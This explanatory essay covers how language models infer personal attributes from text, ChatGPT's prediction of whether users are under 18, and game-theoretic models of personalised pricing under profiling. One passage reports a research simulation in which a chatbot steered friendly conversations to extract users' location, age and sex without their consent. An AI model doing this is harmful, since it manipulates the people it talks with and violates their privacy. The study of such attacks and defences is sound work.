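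A person's name is real evidence of their gender but very weak evidence of their politics. A model that has no evidence and must still pick one answer will be right most often if it guesses the most common group, but all of its errors will then be about people outside that group. If most users of a forum are men, for example, a model that answers "male" whenever it finds no clue will be right most of the time, but it will be wrong about every woman whose posts contain no clue.

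Alizadeh and colleagues also tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, on 1,384 real accounts whose owners had described themselves in a 2018 survey. The models guessed gender most accurately and politics least accurately. Accuracy was above 50% in every case except o3 on politics, which the researchers call well above chance because most questions had three or four options.

But the options weren't equally common. One age group covered everyone from 25 to 64, and the median age in the survey was 33. "Middle class" combined three of the survey's five answers. A program that always answered "25 to 64" and "middle class" without looking at the account might well have passed 50% too. When guessing politics, GPT-4o was significantly less accurate for conservatives than for liberals and moderates.

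The same reasoning shows what a benchmark score would mean for a whole population. Overall accuracy has two parts:

accuracy = (share with a clue × accuracy with a clue) + (share without × accuracy of a blind guess)

On Reddit, 8% of users had an income label, and GPT-4 matched 63% of those labels. Suppose that 35% of all users were in the most common income bracket, and that GPT-4 guessed this bracket for every user without a label. It would then be correct for about 37% of users, barely more than the 35% it would get by guessing that bracket for everyone.

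### Whether the model knows when it is guessing

Blind guesses would do less damage if the model labelled them as guesses, but the evidence so far that models can do this reliably isn't encouraging. In a study of personality that Matšenas and colleagues summarise, GPT-4's stated confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. Di Cursi and colleagues add that asking the model to state its confidence also made its predictions worse. The system in *Social-HUMINT* seemed to be underconfident, so a single correction may not work for every model.

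For concrete facts, Staab and colleagues asked for ranked guesses rather than probabilities. When GPT-4's first guess was wrong, one of its next two was right about two thirds of the time, so keeping all three would give a profiler a rough idea of the alternatives. But the ranking doesn't show how likely the first guess is to be right. Finding that out would require testing the model's calibration against what the people who wrote the posts report about themselves.

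Argus, by contrast, requires evidence before it makes a claim, which lets someone check its reasoning. But sound evidence can still concern the wrong person, as when a photo shows a friend's flat.

### Will better models remove the errors?

One view is that the remaining errors are temporary. On the Reddit profiles, accuracy rose from 51% with the smallest Llama 2 to 85.5% with GPT-4. In Peng and colleagues' benchmark, images, tools and a better method doubled the share of attributes recovered from the same users. More text also helps. In the interviews, GPT-4o mini's correlations were mostly below 0.06 when it read about 100 words and reached 0.22 with about 1,000.

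Other results suggest a limit to how accurately models can guess. Staab and colleagues published 525 short invented comments for testing, and in 2023 GPT-4 inferred the hidden attribute in 73.7% of them. In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026), Yan, Liang and colleagues report 71% for GPT-4o and 68% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same comments. GPT-4 had a small advantage because it also saw the question each comment answered, but even so, the two newer models showed no visible improvement. In the interviews, reading the whole transcript was no better than reading the first part.

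The right view depends on why a guess was wrong. If the text contained a clue that the model missed, a better model will probably find it, and models released since GPT-5.5 may already do so. The Reddit results suggest that many people who post a lot have left such a clue to their location or relationship status.

If the text contains no clue to an attribute, even a more capable model can't infer it from that text, and the profiler needs another source. The profiler could use photographs or records of account behaviour, which OpenAI uses to predict whether a ChatGPT user is under 18. It could also ask the person questions. Staab and colleagues simulated a chatbot that steered friendly conversations towards its user's location, age and sex. Other bots played the users and were instructed not to reveal these details. The chatbot's first guesses were right 59% of the time.

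Misleading clues are the hardest to judge. A longer posting history can show that a post was a joke or that someone has moved house. It helps less when two people share an account, because each new post could come from either of them. The model may also interpret the text correctly and still get someone's personality wrong, because how people describe a bad month isn't the same as how they usually behave.

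Users can also remove clues from their writing. Yan and colleagues tested a method in which a language model finds the revealing phrases in a comment and rewrites them. This cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 71% to about 27%. Blanking out names, places and numbers is less effective. GPT-4 could still infer about 55% of the locations in the Reddit test after a commercial tool had done this.

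## ChatGPT's prediction of whether a user is under 18

OpenAI estimates whether each ChatGPT user is under 18 and restricts the accounts of those it thinks are. A wrong estimate changes what a person can do with the product, whereas a wrong interest label mostly leads to an irrelevant advert. OpenAI announced the plan in September 2025, in *Building towards age prediction*. Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* notes that the announcement followed the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT enabled his suicide.

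OpenAI released the system in January 2026 and planned to extend it to the European Union a few weeks later. On August 18, it launched a version of ChatGPT for 13- to 17-year-olds, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). OpenAI automatically gives this version to anyone who states an age in that range or whom the system estimates to be under 18. The version limits graphic violence, content that promotes extreme dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role play. It still works for most other purposes and has no adverts.

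### The signals and the default

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026) lists four signals: how long the account has existed, the times of day when it is active, how its use changes over time, and the age the user stated. OpenAI doesn't explain what each one contributes. Account age might help because ChatGPT's terms require users to be at least 13, so anyone who obeyed that rule and has had an account for three years is now at least 16. An account that goes quiet during school hours may belong to a pupil. The stated age can be unreliable, because a 15-year-old who wants the adult version has a reason to enter 19.

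On October 8, 2026, the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm reported that OpenAI had revealed new details of the method. They came from a support page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, which added little to January's list of signals. The main addition is the general topics a user talks about, and the Associated Press had already reported in August, in a story carried by ABC News, that the system used types of query. OpenAI's explanations don't give the weight of each signal or the threshold. OpenAI does make clear that a prediction can change, so an account can move into the teen version after months in the adult one, even if its owner gave an adult's date of birth.

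OpenAI's policy is to give users the safer, teen version of ChatGPT when it isn't confident about their age or has incomplete information. *Age Assurance Online* (Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper, 2026) points out that behavioural signals can't reveal a user's age on first contact, so they are more suitable as a backup than as the main check. If OpenAI applied this policy strictly, every new user would start in the teen version and stay there until their behaviour looked adult enough.

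### What is known about the error rates

OpenAI has published no error rates for the system and acknowledges on its support page only that age prediction "is not perfect". Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, an American organisation that rates media for families, complained to Engadget about the lack of error rates in August 2026.

In 2026, after OpenAI postponed an "adult mode" for erotic conversations in early March, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company's age-prediction system had at one point misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* adds that around 100 million teenagers use ChatGPT every week, so a 12% error rate would affect millions of them. OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

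The 12% may not describe the system now in use, since NDTV says it comes from a stage of testing. Multiplying it by 100 million also gives too high a number, because teenagers who state their true age get the teen version whatever the model predicts. The system has a second error rate, the share of adults it mistakes for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that this happened to some adults after the rollout, but not how often.

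### Choosing a threshold

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 10% of accounts belong to minors, and that the system flags 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. Among 1,000 accounts, it would flag 90 of the 100 minors and 45 of the 900 adults. One in three flagged accounts would then belong to an adult, because adults outnumber minors nine to one.

The 10% figure is roughly right for ChatGPT as a whole, which has somewhat more than a billion weekly users. But if half of the minors gave their true age when they signed up, the system would have only the other 50 to find. It would flag 45 of them and the same 45 adults, so half of the users it flagged would be adults.

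The operator can change both rates by moving the threshold. Suppose, as with the models based on Likes, that the scores of minors and adults follow normal curves with the same spread. Rates of 90% and 5% then imply an AUC of 0.98, which is better than any of the Likes models achieved. With all 100 minors back in the example, three thresholds for this one model would give these results:

| Threshold | Minors flagged (of 100) | Minors missed | Adults flagged (of 900) | Adults' share of flagged accounts |
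|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 73 | 27 | 9 | 11% |
| Middle | 90 | 10 | 45 | 33% |
| Low | 98 | 2 | 172 | 64% |

A company under pressure to miss fewer minors could therefore cut the number it misses from 10 to 2 without improving its model. So a lower miss rate isn't evidence of progress unless the company also reports how many adults it wrongly flags as minors.

The best threshold depends on how bad it is to miss a minor compared with restricting an adult. Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 17 more minors and flags 36 more adults, which is worthwhile if missing a minor is at least about twice as bad. Lowering it from middle to low catches 8 more minors and flags 127 more adults, which is worthwhile only if missing a minor is at least about 16 times as bad.

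The same reasoning gives a rule for a single account. Let p be the probability that the user is a minor, M the cost of missing a minor and A the cost of restricting an adult. Leaving the account alone has an expected cost of p × M, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

p > A ÷ (A + M)

If missing a minor is nine times as bad as restricting an adult, the operator should flag every account with more than a 10% probability of belonging to a minor. In the example, an account that has revealed nothing has a 10% probability, so an operator that puts such accounts in the teen version treats a missed minor as at least nine times as bad as a restricted adult. This is consistent with OpenAI's 2025 plan, which put teen safety ahead of privacy and freedom when they conflict.

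Users may weigh these errors differently from OpenAI. The company faces lawsuits if a minor comes to harm, and it loses advertising revenue on each adult it restricts. A restricted adult's irritation affects the company only if the adult complains or leaves. How serious each error is also depends on what the adult version allows. If it included erotica, treating a minor as an adult would be worse, and OpenAI would have reason to lower the threshold and restrict more adults. Torney recalled reports that OpenAI had held back its erotica features partly because the system wasn't identifying enough teenagers.

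### What a face scan or an identity document settles

If an updated prediction moves an adult into the teen version, they can request an age check in their account settings. Persona, an outside identity-verification company, runs the check and asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. According to OpenAI, Persona deletes these within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. If the check confirms that the user is an adult, OpenAI removes the restrictions and stops predicting the account's age.

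A genuine identity document makes a user's age close to certain rather than probable. A selfie alone is less conclusive, because estimating age from a face is another inference with its own errors. Rescorla and colleagues explain that face estimation can't reliably tell people just above an age limit from people just below it, so it has to reject anyone who isn't clearly older. A 19-year-old student's habits and face may both look like a 17-year-old's. The student would then need an identity document, which not everyone has.

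Verification also makes the remaining labels more accurate. If 30 of the 45 adults wrongly flagged at the middle threshold in the example prove their age, 90 minors and 15 adults remain flagged, and the label is right for 86% of flagged accounts, up from 67%. Failure to verify is then evidence that a user is a minor. But some of the remaining 15 adults may not have noticed the change, and others may refuse to show their face to a company they have never dealt with.

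Their reluctance is understandable, because correcting a guess based on login times and topics of conversation means handing over more sensitive data than the guess required. Rescorla and colleagues add that when a separate company checks ages, no technical barrier stops that company and the online service from matching a user's identity to their activity. Few services have adopted safer methods, such as cryptographic proofs that show a user is old enough without revealing who they are.

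An age check also establishes only the age of the person who took it. Suppose the nurse's son does his homework on her ChatGPT account. OpenAI might reasonably flag the account, since a minor is using it. The nurse would verify her age, OpenAI would stop making predictions, and her son would have the adult version for as long as she let him use the account. Preventing this would require a face or fingerprint check each time, which would further reduce privacy.

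### YouTube's version

YouTube began estimating the ages of viewers in the United States on August 13, 2025, starting with a small set of users, according to Android Authority's *PSA* (2025). This was five months before ChatGPT's rollout. Most of the signals Google names concern content, such as the types of information a person has searched for and the categories of videos they have watched. This could be worse for the nurse than OpenAI's method, because three hours of her son's gaming videos would count directly as her viewing.

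Viewers whom YouTube classifies as minors can try to verify their age with an identity document, a selfie or a credit card. A card is easy to use but is weaker evidence of age, since a parent can lend one to a child. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, an American advocacy group, objects that such sensitive data attracts hackers no matter how carefully Google stores it, and cites a recent breach at an age-verification provider.

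### Minors taken for adults

A 15-year-old wrongly placed in the adult version usually has no reason to complain, unlike an adult placed in the teen version. A parent who notices the error can't fix it, because OpenAI allows only the teenager to complete the age check. The age settings don't offer verification to accounts that OpenAI already classes as adult, although a separate web page does.

This imbalance could also mislead OpenAI if it judged its system by the number of users who successfully contested a label. In the example, moving from the middle threshold to the high one would cut the number of wrongly flagged adults from 45 to 9, and complaints would probably fall too. The move would also put 17 more minors in the adult version, but the count of contested labels would not reveal them, so someone would have to look for them separately.

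In September 2026, Common Sense Media's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, tested this prediction for its report *ChatGPT for Teens*. Testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds, then wrote as young adolescents. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours, asking about puberty, locker combinations, summer camps and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never moved the accounts into the teen version or asked for proof of age, even after the testers wrote that they were 13 and its replies acknowledged that age.

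If the system caught 90% of minors within a week, it would miss three independent accounts in a row only once in 1,000 tries. The result is hard to reconcile with a fast and sensitive system, but it doesn't establish how often the system misses minors. The testers' accounts weren't independent, since they all followed a similar plan, and people imitating 13-year-olds may leave different traces from real 13-year-olds. The system might also need more than a week of activity. Fowler, who works with the institute, replies in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (2026) that seven days is already a long time for a child to go without the protections.

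The test also casts doubt on OpenAI's default. When the user of a week-old account claims to be 13 in chats but 19 at registration, their age is clearly uncertain, yet these accounts stayed in the adult version. OpenAI seems to have relied heavily on the age given at registration, the one signal that a teenager can falsify in a few seconds. By the rule above, an operator that thinks missing a minor is nine times as bad as wrongly flagging an adult should flag any account with a probability above 10%. Repeated statements that the user is 13 would normally be enough for that, even though a user who mentions an age may be writing fiction or asking on behalf of a child.

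Predictions based on account history may not work for some minors. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky ask how well OpenAI detects teenagers who use the chatbot without logging in. These users have no account age, stated age or record of past activity, so the model would have little information beyond the conversation itself.

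## A pricing game in which profiling sometimes fails

OpenAI puts an account in the teen version when it knows too little about the user. A seller that personalises prices also needs a default, the price for customers it couldn't profile. The best default depends on who those customers are, and people who would face a high personalised price have a reason to avoid being profiled. Lin, Duan and Huang (2024), in *Personalized Pricing Through Strategic User Profiling in Social Networks*, model this problem mathematically, with one seller and the users of a social network. Their results are proofs and simulations, so they depend on the model's assumptions and aren't evidence of how real customers behave.

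### Posting, profiling and buying

The game has three stages. First, each user chooses a level of activity on the network, x, from 0 (silent) to 1 (spending all their available time there). Users enjoy the network more when other people are active. The benefit is

x × ln(total activity of the other users + ω)

where ω is a number above 1, so the network is worth something even to someone who is alone on it. Because of the logarithm, each extra active user adds less than the one before.

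Next, the seller analyses users' activity to find out each user's valuation, v, which is their willingness to pay for the seller's product. The seller knows how valuations are spread across all users, but not any one user's valuation. If profiling succeeds, the seller learns v exactly and charges that user v. If it fails, the seller charges p, a uniform price for everyone it failed to profile.

Finally, each user buys if the price is no higher than their valuation. Their gain, called the surplus, is the valuation minus the price. A profiled user buys but gains nothing, because the price equals their valuation.

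The chance that the seller succeeds in profiling a user is

λ = δx^α

where α is between 0 and 1, so the risk rises quickly at first and then more slowly. If α is 0.5, someone who is active a quarter of the time already runs half of the maximum risk. This shape is plausible, since Kosinski and colleagues found that each further Like improved predictions less than the one before.

The profiling accuracy, δ, is the chance that profiling succeeds for a fully active user, for whom x^α is 1. It is usually below 1 for reasons the user doesn't control. The software may find no usable pattern in the posts, or the law may keep some of the data from the seller. δ covers both, so a better algorithm and a weaker privacy law have the same effect in the model. Despite its name, δ is closer to sensitivity than to accuracy, because a profile in this model is never wrong.

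### Who goes silent

Posting less is a poor way to hide. With α at 0.5, a user who cuts activity to a quarter loses three quarters of the social benefit but avoids only half the risk. Lin and colleagues prove that the best choice is always full activity or complete silence, so the exact value of α doesn't affect the result.

Let J be the expected social benefit of full activity. A silent user gets no social benefit but always pays the uniform price, so someone with a valuation above p gains v − p. A fully active user gains J for certain, and gains v − p only if profiling fails:

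J + (1 − δ)(v − p)

The two choices are equally good when J = δ(v − p), so the threshold is

v* = p + J ÷ δ

Users with valuations above v* go silent, and everyone else is active. Users whose valuations are below the uniform price have no surplus to protect, so they never go silent.

Suppose that valuations are spread evenly from 0 to 100, δ is 0.5 and J is 10. The threshold is then 20 above whatever uniform price users expect. A user whose valuation is 20 above that price has a one-half chance of losing a surplus of 20. The expected loss is therefore 10, which cancels the social benefit.

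### What a missing profile reveals

To set the uniform price, the seller must work out who is left after profiling. Suppose it expects users with valuations above 80 to be silent. Of 1,000 users, 800 are then active, and the seller profiles half of them.

| | Valuation up to 80 | Valuation above 80 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profiled | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Not profiled | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

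Before profiling, the chance that a user has a valuation above 80 is 20%. Among the 600 users whom the seller fails to profile, 200 have a valuation above 80, so the chance rises to 33%. Failure is evidence of a high valuation because profiling always fails for users above 80 but only half the time for users below it. If everyone were active, profiling would fail equally often at every valuation, and the seller would learn nothing about a user's valuation from a missing profile.

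Lin and colleagues give the seller's full posterior for an unprofiled user's valuation. If V is the highest possible valuation, the probability density is

(1 − δ) ÷ (V − δv*) for valuations up to v*

1 ÷ (V − δv*) for valuations above v*

In the example, these are 1/120 and 1/60, so an unprofiled user is twice as likely to have a valuation near 90 as one near 40, although the two were equally likely at the start.

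The price follows from the same counts. The 400 unprofiled users below the threshold are spread evenly over 80 units of valuation, so each increase of 1 in the price loses five buyers. At a price of p, up to 80, the seller's revenue from unprofiled users is

p × (600 − 5p)

This is highest at a price of 60, where 300 people buy and the seller earns 18,000. At 50, the best price without any profiling, 350 people would buy and it would earn 17,500. In general, the best uniform price is

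p = (V − δv*) ÷ (2(1 − δ))

as long as this is below v*, which it always is once users and seller have both settled on their best choices.

Most of the people offered the higher price aren't hiding. Of the 600 unprofiled users, 400 were fully active but escaped detection. About 50 of them have valuations between 50 and 60, so they would have bought at the old price but don't at the new one.

### When beliefs and behaviour agree

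The threshold depends on the price users expect, and the price depends on the threshold the seller expects. The solution is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a standard idea in game theory for when some players have private information. It requires all players to make their best choice at each stage given their beliefs, and those beliefs to follow, by Bayes' rule, from what the players actually do.

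A uniform price of 50 fails this test. If users expected it, they would go silent above 70, and the seller's best price for the remaining unprofiled users would be 65. If users expected 65, they would go silent only above 85, and the best price would be 57.5. The repeated calculation converges on a threshold of 80 and a price of 60, where users who expect 60 go silent above 80 and a seller that expects silence above 80 charges 60. Lin and colleagues prove that the game has only one such equilibrium when δ is between 0 and 1.

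A user with a valuation of 55, for example, stays active and enjoys a social benefit of 10. If the seller profiles her, she buys at 55 and gains nothing more. If it doesn't, she sees a price of 60 and doesn't buy. Either way, her total payoff is 10.

A user with a valuation of 90 stays silent, pays 60 and has a payoff of 30. If he were active, he would get the social benefit of 10 and have an even chance of paying 60 or 90, for an expected payoff of 25. He is better off by 5 if he stays silent, even though he gives up the social benefit.

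### More accurate profiling

Activity doesn't fall steadily as profiling gets better. The table shows the example at five levels of accuracy, using Lin and colleagues' formulas with the social benefit held at 10. Revenue and payoffs are averages over all users.

| δ | Users active | Uniform price | Users profiled | Seller's revenue | User's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50 | 0% | 25 | 22.5 |
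| 0.2 | 100% | 50 | 20% | 30 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 60 | 40% | 34 | 15 |
| 0.8 | 87.5% | 75 | 70% | 41.9 | 11.3 |
| 1 | 100% | 90 | 100% | 50 | 10 |

Nobody hides when δ is 0.2 or less. Even the user with the most to lose, whose valuation is 100, has at most a one-in-five chance of losing a surplus of 50, and the social benefit makes up for that risk. Missing profiles are then random, so the uniform price stays at 50.

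As δ rises from 0.2 to 0.5, people with high valuations go silent, and above 0.5 they gradually come back. This happens because the threshold, p + 10 ÷ δ, first falls and then rises. Between 0.2 and 0.5, the second term falls from 50 to 20 while the price p rises by only 10. Between 0.5 and 1, the second term falls by only 10 more while the price rises by 30. Hiding protects a user from a personalised price, but it saves them little when the uniform price is 90.

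The uniform price never falls as δ rises, but the reason changes. In the middle range, valuations in the unprofiled group rise because more people with high valuations join it. In the upper range, some of them leave, but the seller profiles more of the active users, most of whom have lower valuations. At a δ of 0.8, only 300 of 1,000 users are unprofiled, and 125 of them are silent people with valuations above 87.5. These people make up 42% of the unprofiled group, compared with 12.5% of all users.

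Lin and colleagues also describe the rising price as the seller's way of encouraging activity, which is a little misleading because the seller sets the price after users have chosen how active to be. The seller charges more because of which users are left, and users who foresee this have less reason to hide. With perfect profiling, nobody pays the uniform price. It is only a deterrent, and any price above 90 would work equally well.

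The seller's revenue rises throughout, but more slowly in the middle range. It grows by 4 per user between 0.2 and 0.5, and by almost 8 between 0.5 and 0.8. Lin and colleagues found the same slowdown in a simulation with 100 users. A company that earns little from a modest improvement in its profiling might conclude that further investment isn't worthwhile, when most of the gains are still to come.

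The share of users who buy the product rises with δ, from half without profiling to 70% when δ is 0.5 and 100% when δ is 1. But the additional buyers gain nothing because they pay their full valuation, and the average user's payoff falls.

Some users benefit slightly from better profiling. When δ is already high, raising it further brings silent people back to the network, which makes it more enjoyable for those who never left. This helps active users whose valuations are below the uniform price, since they had no surplus to lose. In the example, a benefit of 10 requires about 22,000 active users under the formula, and the return of the silent fifth would raise the benefit only to about 10.2.

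### Does it help to tell users?

In the model, informed consent means that users know the seller is profiling them. Lin and colleagues compare the equilibrium under informed consent with the one under secret profiling. When profiling is secret, users suspect nothing and all stay active, so missing profiles are random and the uniform price is 50. The table shows payoffs in the example, again with a social benefit of 10.

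| Valuation | No profiling | Secret profiling | Known profiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 55 | 15 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 80 | 40 | 25 | 20 |
| 90 | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| 100 | 60 | 35 | 40 |
| Average user | 22.5 | 16.25 | 15 |

Knowing about the profiling helps only users with valuations above about 90, who gain more by hiding than they lose on the network. The other 90% are worse off. Some pay more or can't afford the uniform price, and all the active ones have fewer people to talk to. The seller's revenue also falls, from 37.5 per user to 34. Lin and colleagues prove that users with valuations below a cut-off are worse off whenever δ is high enough for some people to hide but less than 1. They suggest that rules meant to make people more aware of profiling may leave most of them worse off.

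*Monopoly price discrimination and privacy* (Belleflamme, 2015) reports a similar result in an older model without a social network. A single seller can identify a consumer's willingness to pay with some probability, and consumers can acquire a technology to hide from it. Consumers as a group are better off without the hiding technology, even if it would have been free. In both models, hiding can benefit the person who does it while harming consumers as a whole.

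However, "most users" includes many whose losses are negligible. In the example, half of all users have valuations below 50 and wouldn't buy at either uniform price. They lose only about 0.2 out of a social benefit of 10.2, because the network is a little quieter. The substantial losses fall on people with valuations between 50 and 90, and are largest for those between 60 and 80, who each lose 5.

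Most of the harm also comes from the profiling itself. Secret profiling reduces the average payoff from 22.5 to 16.25, and users' awareness of it lowers the payoff by only another 1.25, to 15. The model can therefore support stronger regulation as easily as weaker. Since δ partly reflects legal limits on profiling, a law that reduced it from 0.5 to 0.2 would raise the average payoff from 15 to 20, even with every user fully informed.

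Consent in the model is also very limited, since the only way to refuse profiling is to stop using the network. Lin and colleagues analyse another case in which users decide whether to disclose their data and have no social benefit at stake. In the equilibrium that is best for users, those with valuations up to 50 disclose, the rest don't, and the uniform price stays at 50. If people could refuse profiling and still use the network, something similar could happen, and users would do as well as with no profiling. That isn't guaranteed, because the disclosure case also has equilibria with uniform prices of up to about 67 when δ is 0.5.

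Finally, users in the model care about profiling only because it affects the price they pay. Someone who dislikes being watched or fears a data leak also benefits from knowing about the profiling, and the model's payoffs omit that benefit. Actual consent and disclosure rules also differ from the model's.

### Announcing a price and then breaking the promise

Lin and colleagues also consider a seller that announces its uniform price before users decide how active to be. After profiling, it charges profiled users their own valuations and keeps to the announced price only for the rest. Users foresee this, so the announcement doesn't deceive them. The seller benefits because announcing a high price early can persuade users that hiding isn't worthwhile.

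In the example, the best price to announce is about 66.7. Only users with valuations above 86.7 then go silent, and the seller profiles 43% of users instead of 40%. But it has committed to a price that is too high for the unprofiled users who remain. It earns more from profiled users and less from the others, and its total revenue rises by only 1%, from 34 to about 34.3 per user.

Lin and colleagues prove that the improvement can never exceed 12.5%. In their simulations it was below 2%, while the variance of revenue was up to 14% higher, because more of the revenue depended on whether profiling succeeded. They advise sellers against the practice because the gain is small even before counting the risks of damaging their reputation and breaking rules on pricing fraud.

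### How much depends on the assumptions

The model assumes that the seller sees whether profiling succeeded but not how active a user was. A seller that could recognise silent accounts would know that their owners had valuations above 80, and would charge them at least 80. The user with a valuation of 90 would then gain at most 10 by hiding, less than he would get by being active. Lin and colleagues justify the assumption by saying that privacy rules keep the raw data from sellers. But a real seller might easily notice that a customer has an empty profile, and hiding would then be much less useful.

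The assumption that a profile is never false is hard to reconcile with the evidence on profiling. Even the best predictions of income from Facebook data explained only about a quarter of the variance, so a seller is more likely to have a rough estimate of a user's valuation than an exact figure or nothing. Lin and colleagues say their method can handle a signal that gives a range of possible valuations. If the seller knew only that a user's valuation was equally likely to be anywhere between 80 and 100, its best price would be 80, and a user with a valuation of 90 would keep a surplus of 10. Rough profiles therefore give people less reason to hide, but false signals cause different problems.

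The model also assumes that users' valuations are independent, so a user's friends reveal nothing about that user. But friends often have similar tastes, and *Learning From Social Interactions* (Lin, Duan and Huang, 2024), by the same researchers, drops this assumption. In its model, two people know each other, and each has either a high or a low valuation of a product. They enjoy talking about the product if their valuations match and find it awkward if they don't. The seller sees whether they talk and charges the first buyer a high price to find out that buyer's valuation. If the two talk and the first buys, the seller charges the second a high price as well.

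Two friends with high valuations can avoid this by not talking, so that they look like people with different tastes. One friend's silence would be enough, because the seller can only observe conversations in which both take part. But each decides alone, so both may go silent and lose more of the friendship than necessary. As a result, buyers who know about the seller's method can again be worse off on average, unless the gap between the high and low valuations is large enough. Their awareness costs the seller at most 8.3% of its revenue, and Lin and colleagues advise sellers to tell buyers what they are doing because secrecy is legally risky.

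The assumption of a single seller probably exaggerates the harm from profiling more than any other assumption does. A seller can't charge someone 90 for a product that a competitor offers them for 70. In *Competitive Imperfect Price Discrimination and Market Power*, Belleflamme, Lam and Vergote study two firms that sell the same product and can each identify a consumer's valuation with some probability. If only one firm can profile, or both profile exactly the same people, competition pushes prices down to the cost of production. If both can profile but one is better at it, both make a profit. In a working-paper version, they add that when prices don't fall to the cost of production, stricter privacy rules have ambiguous effects on consumers.

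However, making it easier to hide can hurt consumers even when firms compete. *The value of personal information in markets with endogenous privacy* (Montes, Sand-Zantman and Valletti, 2017) models two competing firms and consumers who can pay to keep their information from being used for pricing. In this model, consumers as a group do better when this protection costs more, while the firms' profits fall.

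Users also need to know δ and predict the uniform price, which is hard. Most Facebook users in the Pew survey hadn't known that the company kept a list of their interests. Suppose that a user with a valuation of 75 correctly expects a price of 60 but believes that δ is 0.8 when it is really 0.5. This user would go silent and get a payoff of 15, although being active would have given an expected 17.5. If everyone instead thought that δ was below 0.2, nobody would hide. A seller that realised this would charge 50, and the outcome would be the same as with secret profiling. Informing people could therefore have little effect if they don't believe that the profiling works.

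### Results that survive the extensions

Lin and colleagues relax some of their other assumptions. If some people enjoy social networks more than others, each type has its own threshold, and those who enjoy the network most are least willing to leave. The researchers don't solve for the full equilibrium in this case, so the effects on prices and payoffs remain unresolved.

In another extension, users benefit only from the activity of their own friends, and the seller can vary the default price with a user's position in the network. Lin and colleagues tested this on 100 people and 215 friendships from Facebook data, with invented valuations. People with more friends had higher thresholds, meaning they had to value the product more before going silent. The number of friends alone predicted the threshold well.

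The main pattern also holds for some other distributions of valuations, including ones where low valuations are more common than high ones. The game still has a single equilibrium with a threshold, and in numerical tests activity still falls and then recovers as δ rises. But the proof that informed consent hurts most users covers only evenly spread valuations.

Lin and colleagues found the same pattern of activity and prices when they based the valuations on 92 handbag purchases from Baselight's *Consumer Behavior And Shopping Habits Dataset*, which they describe as real-world data. They treated each buyer's payment as their valuation, although a buyer might have been willing to pay more, and they invented the social network connecting the buyers. It isn't clear that the purchases were real either. The dataset's description gives no source for the records, and Baselight also lists a ChatGPT-generated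 shopping dataset with some of the same columns. The handbag test shows that the pattern doesn't require evenly spread valuations, but it provides little evidence about how real shoppers would respond to profiling.

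## Pricing when the profile may be wrong

In the social-network game, a profile was either exact or missing, and a missing one was evidence of a high valuation. Real profiles are usually somewhere in between. The seller has a label that is right more often than chance and must decide whether it is accurate enough to act on.

Suppose that half of a seller's customers would pay up to 100 for a product and the other half up to 60. Without any information about individual customers, the seller does best to charge everyone 60, which earns 60 per customer, compared with 50 at a price of 100. Suppose then that a profiler labels each customer "high" or "low", and that each label is right with probability q. Quoting 100 to a customer labelled "high" earns 100q on average, while quoting 60 always earns 60. The seller should therefore quote 100 only if q is above 0.6. If the labels are right 58% of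 the time, they are better than chance, but the seller should still charge everyone 60.

The table shows what happens as the labels improve. Customers labelled "low" pay 60 throughout, and all amounts are averages per customer.

| Chance that a label is right (q) | Price for "high" label | Seller's revenue | Consumers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 or less | 60 | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| 0.65 | 100 | 62.5 | 7 | 69.5 |
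| 0.7 | 100 | 65 | 6 | 71 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 70 | 4 | 74 |
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 80 |

When q is 0.7, the seller gains an average of 5 per customer and consumers lose 14. The loss falls on the 35% of customers who have high valuations and the correct label, since each of them pays 40 more. Another 15% have high valuations but the label "low", and they keep their surplus of 40. The 15% who have low valuations but the label "high" don't buy, which wastes an average of 9 per customer (15% of 60). They lose no surplus, because 60 was already the most they would pay, but this result depends on the model having only two valuations. Someone who would have paid 80 and now saw a price of 100 would lose 20.

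Most of the harm to consumers comes as soon as the labels are good enough for the seller to use. Just above that threshold of 0.6, consumer surplus drops from 20 to about 8, while the seller gains almost nothing.

### Treating a guess as a fact

A seller that overestimates q, the accuracy of its labels, can do worse than one with no labels. If the labels are right only 55% of the time but the seller takes them as fact, it expects to earn 80 per customer but earns 57.5, less than the 60 it would have earned by ignoring them. Consumer surplus also falls, from 20 to 9.

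This mistake is easier to make when few customers have the high valuation. Suppose that only 20% do and q is 0.7. Of every 100 customers, the profiler correctly labels 14 "high" and wrongly labels another 24 "high", so only 37% of the "high" labels are right. A seller that took 70% accuracy to mean that 70% of the "high" labels were right would charge all 38 customers 100 and earn 51.2 per customer overall, about 15% less than if it charged everyone 60. Here, the profiler would have to label about 86% of customers correctly before its labels were worth using.

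The seller can discover some of its errors from refusals. If it believes its labels are perfect and 45% of the people quoted 100 don't buy, something is clearly wrong. But a high-value customer labeled "low" buys at 60, and the sale looks the same as one to a low-value customer. To find these errors, the seller would have to quote some people a price that ignores their label.

Estimates of what a buyer will pay need the same caution. When the valuation is between 80 and 100, as in the earlier example, a seller may do best to charge less than its best estimate, because charging slightly more than the buyer will pay loses the whole sale, while charging slightly less loses only the difference.

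### When profiling lowers a price

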